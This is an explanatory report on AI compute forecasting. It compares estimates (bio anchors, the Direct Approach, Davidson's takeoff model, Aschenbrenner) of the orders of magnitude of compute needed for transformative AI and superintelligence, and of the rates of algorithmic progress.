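Suppose that the text has to hold up for 21,000 tokens, roughly the middle of Epoch AI's range. The loss must then come within 53 × 2.2 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 0.0055 of the floor. With the cheapest mix of parameters and data, and the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. (The 90% is an assumption made here for illustration.)

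This estimate is very sensitive to the assumed text length and slowdown factor. For a text of 5,600 tokens, the length of a typical scientific paper by Epoch AI's estimate, the same calculation gives 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 4 OOMs less. Epoch AI's 80% range for the length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which corresponds to a range of about 13 OOMs of compute. The slowdown factor comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and moving it from the median to the 15th or 85th percentile changes the result by almost 5 OOMs. These two guesses therefore contribute much more uncertainty than the scaling law, which is the best-measured part of the method.

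Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound. A model must be competent to pass for a human scientist, but it could do excellent research without passing. For example, readers might recognise its writing by a favourite phrase, and removing that phrase would take more compute without improving the research. Other methods may also produce good reasoning with less compute than imitating people requires.

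To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved each requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, reducing the gap in orders of magnitude to five sevenths of its size. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP thus became about 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI also lowered the probability of requirements near 10²⁵ FLOP, since training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the distribution gave a median arrival date of 2029, with a 10% probability of arrival before 2025 and a 10% probability of arrival after 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as an extrapolation, not as its considered view.

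In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that he believed fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, with 2022 algorithms, to train a model roughly indistinguishable from a human over texts longer than a scientific paper. The figure allows for scientific text being harder than the internet text behind the scaling law. Because it was an upper bound, he centred his estimate for transformative AI on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, about two thirds of the probability lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP.

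His date was 2045, much later than the model's median, because he allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong. He also argued that the compute needed to run AI workers would be a separate constraint. All the AI chips of 2023 could do about 10²² FLOP per second, enough to run 10 million brains at Carlsmith's figure, compared with a human workforce of around 3 billion. This argument is reasonable when applied to transforming an economy quickly, but much weaker when applied to AI research, where even a fraction of 10 million extra workers would be an enormous addition.

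### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo supposes that the researchers of 2020 keep their ideas but suddenly have a trillion times more compute, which takes a GPT-3-sized training run from 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. They could then try projects that had required too much compute, such as simulating evolution or training game-playing agents with networks as large as a brain. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that at least one of these projects would be transformative, without first specifying exactly what transformative AI requires.

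A reader who answers 80%, for example, puts 80% of the probability on compute requirements below 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. If we assume, also for illustration, that this probability is spread evenly over the 12 OOMs, each OOM accounts for 6.7%, and crossing six of them would bring a 40% chance of reaching transformative AI. For comparison, Cotra gives 65% of her weight to anchors with medians below 10³⁵ FLOP, although parts of those anchors' distributions lie above it.

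The exercise helps show where two people disagree. Someone who expects transformative AI to be many decades away has to say either that a trillion times more compute would not be enough or that the world will take very long to get it. But the exercise produces no new evidence. People's intuitions about experiments at 10³⁵ FLOP are weak evidence, and how they spread their probability over smaller amounts of compute is a further guess.

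### Very low and very high estimates

The neural-network anchors, the genome anchor and the Direct Approach all assume that training will scale roughly as it does for today's neural networks. Steven Byrnes rejects this assumption in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), which explores what would follow if human intelligence came from a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, one that people could understand but had not yet discovered.

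Byrnes thinks that if human-level AI needs an algorithm nobody has discovered yet, the scaling laws of neural networks can't predict how much compute it would take to train. The fact that no company has trained such a system for a few million dollars isn't evidence that it would cost more, because nobody can run an algorithm they don't have. Byrnes also thinks most of the case for multiplying Carlsmith's estimate by 1,000 is wrong. The estimate already translates neurons into computer operations, so adding a penalty for the inefficiency of human-made things counts that inefficiency twice.

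His own estimate would be lower than the lifetime anchor. For example, a circuit of perhaps 30 neurons might send a wave of activity around in a loop. Simulating all 30 takes far more work than writing one line of code for a sine wave, which does the same job. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could take such shortcuts everywhere. Given his assumptions, he saw a greater than 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million.

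By 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes was defending the scenario as what he actually expected. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute used to train the large language models of 2022. One of the largest of those, Google's PaLM, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At an assumed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one card would take about ten months to do that much computation.

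If Byrnes is right, the remaining gap in OOMs is the wrong measure, because the missing piece is an idea. He expects that tens of thousands of actors could train superintelligence once the idea is out, and that knowing where all the large data centres are would help governments only a little. The evidence for his view is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and grows from a fairly small genome. The evidence against it is that people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the algorithm without finding one that competes with language models. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas take a long time to find. That is true, but it makes his hypothesis very hard to test before somebody succeeds.

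At the other extreme, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, 5 to 6 OOMs more than Carlsmith's central figure. The paper uses this to estimate the cost of running a system and does not give a requirement for training one. But over a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds, such a brain would perform 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. The neural-network anchors in Cotra's model would rise more, because each extra OOM of speed adds about 2 OOMs of training compute, since a bigger network also needs more data. The medium-horizon anchor would therefore rise by 10 to 12 OOMs, to well above the evolution anchor.

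Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach their headline figure of 0.4% by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. Two depend directly on computing. They give a 16% chance that a human-equivalent system costs less than $25 an hour to run, and a 46% chance that industry builds enough chips and power for it. The other steps include algorithms, fast learning, cheap robots, and avoiding war, regulation and pandemics. If both computing steps were certain, the result would still be only 5.4%, so most people who find the estimate too low must disagree with more than the brain figure.

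Their target explains a good deal of this. It is AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost and at scale. A system that could only automate AI research would fall far short of that, though it might well be at the danger level.

### The estimates in OOMs above GPT-4

The table's physical column divides each estimate by GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without adjusting for changes in methods since the estimate's reference year. The next column adjusts for GPT-4's better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the gain from mid-2020 to March 2023 is 1.3 OOMs. For the estimates from 2022 and 2023, the reference is GPT-4's own methods.

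The last column measures the gap between each estimate and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026. That run is 0.7 OOMs larger than GPT-4's and benefits from another 3.7 years of progress, or 1.8 OOMs. A negative number means the system is already past the estimate.

| Estimate | FLOP (reference year) | Physical OOMs above GPT-4 | Effective OOMs above GPT-4 | Effective OOMs above a 10²⁶ run of late 2026 |
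|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, brain-like algorithm | 2.5 × 10²¹ | −3.9 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Cotra, lifetime | 10²⁸ (2020) | 2.7 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| One lifetime at the brain speed of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 3.7 to 4.7 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10³² (2020) | 6.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Matthew Barnett, central estimate | 10³² (2023) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
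| Cotra, genome | 10³³ (2020) | 7.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ (2020) | 9.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Kokotajlo, +12 OOMs | 10³⁵ (2020) | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Matthew Barnett, soft upper bound | 10³⁵ (2022) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10³⁷ (2020) | 11.7 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Cotra, evolution | 10⁴¹ (2020) | 15.7 | 14.4 | 11.9 |

The first and third estimates have no effective-compute figure because they do not assume the deep-learning methods of a particular year. Kokotajlo's row gives the amount of compute in his thought experiment, not a prediction of how much transformative AI needs.

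The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed threefold yearly improvement. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, which is an improvement of about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the medium-horizon anchor would still be 7.8 OOMs away in late 2026 instead of 5.4.

### How the forecasts have aged

According to the table, the best systems passed the lifetime anchor's median some time ago, yet the world economy has not been transformed. This does not completely refute the anchor, which was always a wide distribution with a long tail above the median, but it is evidence against the idea that deep learning needs only a thousand times a child's computation. Byrnes's view is unaffected because nobody has tried his algorithm.

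The evolution and long-horizon anchors now look too high. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals ten seconds of evolution, yet models trained with about that much compute have answered open questions in mathematics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' brain figure also looks too high, since it equates the same run with between 28 hours and 12 days of one person's brain activity. These comparisons suggest that machine learning gets far more from each operation than the estimates allow, but they don't prove it, because a system can be very good at mathematics and still lack something that transformative AI requires.

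The short- and medium-horizon anchors have done better. Scott Alexander probably misreads the short-horizon anchor when he says in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that it is already ruled out. His reason is that by February 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a small change during training, and a model can learn from short-horizon feedback and then complete long tasks. Predicting the next token has about the shortest horizon possible, and models built largely on that now do work that takes people hours. If anything, this is evidence for short horizons. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has longer horizons, and if it takes up a growing share of training, the medium-horizon anchor could still turn out to be closer.

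Matthew Barnett's estimate also remains plausible. The best systems used 4.2 OOMs less training compute than the centre of his distribution, or 1.4 standard deviations. His distribution therefore gave only about an 8% chance that transformative AI would need no more compute than they used, so its absence is unsurprising. Someone who answered Kokotajlo's question with 80%, spread evenly across the 12 OOMs, should have lowered their estimate somewhat more. Training compute has grown through about 6 of those OOMs without success, which lowers the chance that the other 6 will be enough from 80% to about 66%.

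The Direct Approach's claim to be an upper bound has also held up well. OpenAI's models became much more capable from GPT-4o to o3 while the pretraining loss barely changed, so imitating text more closely was clearly not the only way to improve them.

Alexander concludes that Cotra erred more on how fast effective compute would grow than on how much AGI would need. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. According to Epoch AI data that John Crox used, it grew 10.7 times a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander adds that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the original forecast, since the extreme anchors roughly cancel out.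 The 2030 date matches current expectations, but that does not yet make it a successful prediction, and nobody will know whether the estimate of the compute needed was right until someone builds AGI.

These forecasters have mostly shortened their timelines. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to about 2040, according to Alexander. Matthew Barnett revised his published distribution after critics objected that its probability of transformative AI before 2030 was too low. The revised probability is 18%.

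Taken at face value, the central estimates that have held up best imply that transformative AI needs about 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best systems of late 2026. Each estimate is uncertain by at least that much, and the low end of the range is almost no additional compute. The low end matters most for deciding when to pause, because AI may become dangerous before it becomes transformative.

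## How many factors of ten lie between human-level AI and superintelligence

No one has built a human-level system or a superintelligence, so forecasters have to extrapolate the distance between them. They have done so from how AI abilities spread across the tasks of an economy, from the gains between past models, and from the differences between people. Their estimates range from zero to more than six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, depending on the method and the definition of superintelligence.

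### Davidson's effective-FLOP gap

The most detailed estimate covers the range just below human level. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them. He calls this the effective-FLOP gap.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. It counts as cognitive anything that people could do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. AI must also be able to do the work "readily", meaning that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so AI that did a fifth of their work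 would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

Tom Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all tasks takes 4 orders of magnitude more training compute than AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He puts the two requirements at 10³⁶ and 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. If methods have improved threefold a year since mid-2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 is worth about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. By his numbers, AI that can do 20% of tasks would then still be 3 orders of magnitude away.

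The evidence for a small gap comes mostly from brains. Davidson assumes that a 10% bigger brain adds about 5 IQ points. A brain ten times bigger is 24 such steps, or 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to take AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. If a model ten times bigger also needs ten times the data, it takes 100 times the training compute, so the gap is two factors of ten. If it needs only the same amount of data, as a bigger brain learning over the same lifetime would, the gap is one factor of ten.

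A comparison with other primates gives a similar answer. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's work, humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and the other great apes have 7.5 to 9 billion. Humans do all of the economy's cognitive work with a cortex about twice the size of that of other great apes, which can do almost none of it. If training data grows in proportion to size, doubling the size of a model takes four times the training compute, or 0.6 OOMs.

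Companies often can't hand over a fifth of a job to AI without reorganising the rest, so an AI good enough to take over that fifth easily may already be close to doing the whole job.

Evidence from AI itself points to a larger gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Language models also looked set to solve some benchmarks with about 4 OOMs less training compute than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do. Horizon length, the amount of experience needed per data point, could widen the gap further. If the easiest fifth of tasks need only 10 seconds per data point but the hardest need a month, that difference alone is more than 5 OOMs.

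Davidson's 4 OOMs is a compromise between these lines of evidence. The reviewer objects that the brain comparisons give only a lower limit, because they describe one kind of mind getting bigger, and some tasks are far harder for AI than for people for reasons unrelated to size. The reviewer argues that when several lower limits disagree, the highest should be used, not a value in between. The extra compute needed for different kinds of tasks can also add up. If the hardest language task needs 4 OOMs more than the easiest, and tasks learned by reinforcement need another 4, the gap could exceed 8 OOMs.

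This criticism seems right about the 20% gap. It also weakens the argument from apes. A chimpanzee's mind is built much like ours, so if it were scaled up, it would match us on most tasks at about the same size, whereas an AI can be superhuman at one task and useless at another. The reviewer still thought there was a good chance that a new technique, such as having models reason in written steps, would bring AI to human level within a few years. Reasoning models have since proved this partly right, though they have not reached human level.

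### From OOMs to years

The time between the two points depends on the size of the gap and the speed of crossing it. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases:

| Case | Gap | Growth in effective compute | Time from 20% of tasks to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs a year | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs a year | about 3 years |
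| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years |

The time to cross the gap differs by a factor of 32 between the extreme cases, although the gap itself differs only by a factor of 8, because a small gap tends to go with fast growth. If AI is easy to develop, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when a developer starts to cross the gap, so the developer can cross much of it by moving more chips to that run. In 2023 Davidson estimated that this share could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but by only 1 to 2 if the growth started in 2030.

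AI's contribution to research also shortens the crossing, from about 12 years to about 5 in his simulation of the best-guess scenario. After allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, he gets a median of about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

Davidson says less about what happens after AI reaches human level. His best guess is that superintelligence follows within a year. His main reason is that human-level AI would increase the research effort on software more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort brought ten doublings a year, methods would improve about a thousandfold, or 3 OOMs, in that year. His guess therefore fits a gap of about 3 OOMs or less, unless progress sped up by much more than tenfold.

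### Counting from past jumps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence by comparing it with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), he puts that jump at about 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute and compares it to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Another 5 orders of magnitude, starting from AI that is already as good as expert AI researchers, should then give a system vastly smarter than people.

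He expects to get the 5 OOMs from algorithms alone. Researchers were gaining about 0.5 OOMs a year, so 5 OOMs would take them ten years, and he thinks automated researchers could make the same progress in one. He could be wrong about that speed even if he is right that 5 OOMs would be enough.

The count of 5 OOMs excludes improvements made after pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes them and puts the same jump at about 7 OOMs. If they are counted, a second jump of that size should also need about 7.

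An extra OOM of training compute doesn't always bring the same gain. Each one lowers pretraining loss by a little less than the one before. Scores on any single benchmark usually stay near zero, rise quickly, and then flatten once the model answers nearly every question correctly.

The length of tasks that models can complete, by contrast, grows by a constant multiple with each OOM of training compute. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, estimates that ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks that take people about five times as long. Five OOMs would then multiply task length by 5⁵ ≈ 3,100, extending it from an hour to about a year and a half of full-time work. These gains accelerate when measured in hours but are steady when measured in doublings, and knowing how much compute was used doesn't tell us which is the right way to measure intelligence.

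We can partly test Aschenbrenner's scale against recent models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 is about 2.5 OOMs above GPT-4 in effective compute, if methods improved threefold a year. That is half of Aschenbrenner's jump, so on his scale the new models should be about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. They seem to have advanced further than that in mathematics, since they now prove results that specialists had tried and failed to prove. But mathematics is unusually easy to train for, because computers can check many of the answers, so this progress is probably weak evidence about the average task.

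Another weakness of the comparison is that the next 5 OOMs may improve models less than the last 5 did. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, developers trained models on text by people who were better than the models at most things, but no such text exists for abilities beyond those of the best human experts. I would put more weight on this than on the exact number of OOMs.

### Using human variation as a yardstick

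Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the range of human ability is narrow. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains his argument that people think the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee is about as large as the step from an average person to Einstein. But on measures such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution involved, the second step is tiny compared with the first. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein almost at once.

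Suppose that the range from three standard deviations below the human average to three above, which is 90 IQ points, corresponds to 2 OOMs of effective compute. Each standard deviation then corresponds to a third of an OOM. Davidson's brain figures are close to this, since they equate 2 OOMs with 120 points, and so 1.5 OOMs with 90 points.

Suppose also that an average AI researcher is two standard deviations above the general population and the best researcher is four. The step between them costs 0.7 OOMs. A system as far above the best researcher as that researcher is above the average person needs four more standard deviations, or 1.3 OOMs, so the whole distance from average researcher to superintelligence is 2 OOMs. The table shows how much this depends on the first assumption and on what counts as "far above":

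| Assumed width of the human range | Average researcher to the best | Best researcher to 4 standard deviations above | Best researcher to 10 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 OOMs | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 OOMs | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

None of these estimates is well supported. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* puts the difference in brain compute between less and more intelligent people at under 1 OOM. Even the link between intelligence and neuron count is partly a guess. People with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, apparently nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. Davidson gets 2 OOMs for a tenfold bigger brain, but half of that depends on bigger brains learning from more data, and his reviewer knows of no evidence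 that people with bigger brains do.

A deeper problem with treating clever people as scaled-up versions of average ones is that their brains are about the same size. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) points out that, across species, intelligence rises so slowly with brain size that a noticeable difference takes a great many extra neurons. Something other than size must therefore explain much of the wide variation in human ability, perhaps more efficient learning. A developer who found the equivalent for AI might get from the level of an average researcher to that of the best with no extra compute, while one who relied on scale alone might need several OOMs more.

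The right-hand column of the table is also less reliable than the others. An IQ score measures how rare a result is among people, and there are no people ten standard deviations above the best researcher to compare with. The calculation assumes that the scale continues in equal steps.

### How Google DeepMind defines superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that first appeared in June 2026 (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. It uses AGI to mean a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is below the level of a skilled professional. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do it perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so that they can't win by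 building an ASI first. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, requires only that superintelligence be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on a continuum based on an agent's average performance over all computable tasks. They deliberately leave the thresholds imprecise, so the distance between the two has no fixed value on their scale. They do estimate how fast effective compute grows. Each year, better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, growing investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, a gap of two factors of ten would take two years to cross, and a gap of six would take six.

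The forum estimate of task length gives a crude number for their definition. Take a system that can do what one expert does in ten years, and treat the work of 20,000 experts over the same ten years as a single task 20,000 times as long. At a factor of five per OOM, the distance is

log₁₀ 20,000 ÷ log₁₀ 5 ≈ 6.2 OOMs

This is probably too high, because a group's work isn't one long task, and a developer could divide much of it among copies of the same system.

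The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all happen at once. Developers could keep scaling compute, models and data. They could find a new paradigm, such as a very different architecture. Many AGI systems could work together as a collective more capable than any member. Or AI could improve AI, possibly even on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates. Counting factors of ten fits the first route best, since only that route has past trends to extrapolate, and a new paradigm could suddenly make the count meaningless.

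Genewein and colleagues also list seven possible bottlenecks and consider the importance of each an open question. Some would mainly slow progress from AGI to superintelligence. Money, chips and energy may not keep up, research may get harder, and governments or companies may deliberately slow down. Neural networks may also be the wrong approach, in which case even AGI would stay out of reach.

The other three could make the distance itself longer. Developers may run out of good training data. Models that learned from human concepts may be unable to form new ones, which could hold individual systems near human level. And nobody has a quick, general way to judge work that is better than any human could produce, so training may lack the feedback it needs. Each problem has proposed remedies, such as simulations and model-generated data. Game-playing systems like AlphaZero became superhuman through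 self-play, but games have clear rules and an unambiguous winner.

### Diminishing returns and uneven abilities

Extra compute may bring less and less extra ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities, without claiming to know which is right. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute brings only steady progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. Redwood Research addresses the same question for AI that already matches the best humans in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, and warns that its answer is unusually speculative.

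Gains in ability may also have diminishing effects on the world. Davidson offers what he calls a wild guess that unlimited human-level AI, with no additional equipment, would multiply world output by only about 6, though it might make hardware research about 100 times faster. Superintelligence would face similar limits wherever progress depends on slow physical experiments. These limits are a good reason to doubt predictions of overnight economic transformation, but they are less reassuring about catastrophe, since an attack on computer systems, for example, needs hardly any new equipment.

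AI's abilities are also uneven. By the time an AI can do the hardest cognitive task as well as a skilled person, it will have had far more training than it needed for the easiest. Davidson's best guess implies that the last fifth of the economy's tasks might take up to 4 OOMs more training than the first. So the first human-level system would already be superhuman at many things, as Genewein and colleagues also expect. This doesn't necessarily shorten the distance to superintelligence, which also requires ability at nearly every task, including those hardest for AI. But the danger level may require only a few abilities, such as AI research and hacking, so a system could reach it while still failing at ordinary office work.

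### Many copies instead of more training

A developer that has trained one human-level system can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner expects the chips of the late 2020s to support about 100 million human-equivalent researchers, assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. He adds that a developer could instead run fewer copies faster, such as 1 million at about 100 times human speed.

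The same method works for a smaller stock of chips. Suppose that a cluster trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 95 days, so it performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Suppose too that the model uses 10¹² parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. At 100 tokens a minute, one copy needs 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and the cluster can run

(1.2 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 million copies

Chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training, so the true number might be a tenth of that. If each copy instead needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the central estimate for a human brain, the cluster could run only 12,000 copies. That is still about the size of the expert groups in DeepMind's definition, and the copies wouldn't need to sleep.

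Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster human-level systems would fall short of ASI. On that view, getting from human-level AI to ASI takes no additional training compute and depends instead on how many chips are available to run the model. Davidson sets a more demanding endpoint of 10 billion copies, at which AI's collective abilities clearly overtake humanity's.

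Copies may be worth less than the same number of people. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together. If a problem is too hard for any member, adding members may not help. In AI research, the copies would also have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

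Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies if extra researchers are so valuable. Aschenbrenner accepts that a million times more research effort wouldn't make progress a million times faster. He still expects a tenfold speed-up, because the copies could avoid bugs, choose experiments better and learn from one another's results.

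Even if copies of a human-level AI never amount to superintelligence, a few hundred thousand of them working tirelessly as expert hackers or AI researchers could plausibly cause a catastrophe or build a more dangerous successor. A pause that only capped training compute wouldn't restrict them, because running a finished model doesn't count as training. So it would be unwise to treat the factors of ten between human-level AI and superintelligence as a safety margin.

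The table lists the arguments for each size of gap, with the ranges below and above human level treated separately. The middle row has the most direct evidence from AI systems, although for the range above human level that evidence is a single past jump.

| Size of gap | From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them | From human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None (0 OOMs) | No argument for this | Millions of fast copies together outperform large groups of experts |
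| Small (about 1 to 2 OOMs) | Modest differences in brain size go with large differences in ability, and automating part of a job is nearly as hard as automating all of it | The human range covers about 2 OOMs, and superintelligence is as far above the best researcher as that researcher is above the average person |
| Middle (about 3 to 5 OOMs) | Two more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would be enough, and AI solves some benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others | Another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be enough |
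| Large (6 OOMs or more) | The hardest tasks need much longer experience per data point, on top of being harder for AI in other ways | One system must match the work of 20,000 experts without relying on copies, and gains shrink once there is no better human work to learn from |

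## How better algorithms shrink the gap while hardware stands still

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can still build better models, because new methods and better data get more out of each operation. The speed of improvement largely determines how much a compute cap achieves. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x per year, or 0.2 to 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Much of the spread arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities.

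### Fixed capability or fixed compute

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of capability and track the compute needed to reach it. If reaching a given test score took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year, methods have become four times as efficient, a gain of 0.6 OOMs. The other way is to fix the amount of compute and track how much better the models get.

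To convert between the two, one has to know how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the relation

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs e^(Δb ÷ k) times less compute for the same capability. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama families, since the models in each family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A given capability therefore took e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times less compute each year.

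The gain in capability is better established than the saving in compute. With k estimated from the Llama 2 family alone, b rises by 0.26 a year and compute needs fall fourfold. With k estimated from Llama 3.1, b rises by 0.40 a year and compute needs fall twentyfold. The savings differ by a factor of 5 and the capability gains by only 1.5, because the saving is calculated with k in an exponent. When k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so it takes a lot of compute to match even a modest improvement in methods.

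The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods at fixed compute contributed about 0.3 of that, or roughly half. Ho and colleagues also fitted capability to the length of tasks that models can complete. By that fit, a gain of 0.3 units roughly triples that length (e^(3.69 × 0.3) ≈ 3.0) with no increase in training compute.

Researchers found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that such figures depend heavily on the capability threshold chosen. Early methods could reach an easy threshold with slightly bigger training runs, so better algorithms seem to add little. But if the threshold is hard, those methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and better algorithms then seem to explain nearly all the progress.

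### The measured rates

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study with Anson Ho as first author. It covers hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures pretraining loss. The method takes a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and training data, and lets both grow in effective size over time:

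effective parameters = actual parameters × e^(growth rate × years)

The fit estimates a separate growth rate for training data and finds the pair of rates that best explains the fall in loss. This method assumes that all developers in a given year are equally good, which Ho now calls clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

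*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates sixfold algorithmic progress a year, with a range of 1 to 50 times. The estimate uses 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so it includes some improvements made after pretraining. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their date, instead of the most capable models, they got about 9 times a year.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of 13 levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher picked out the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median decline was 1.2 OOMs a year, a factor of 16. The average decline, weighted toward the levels he trusted most, was 1.76 OOMs a year, a factor of almost 60.

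Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but as Scher acknowledges, nobody improved methods by an order of magnitude in that week. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B after a critic objected to them. The weighted average then fell to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16, so the median is probably the better number to use.

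Scher also compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of at least 40 a year. A single pair of models is weak evidence, but this estimate doesn't depend on fitting a line through outliers.

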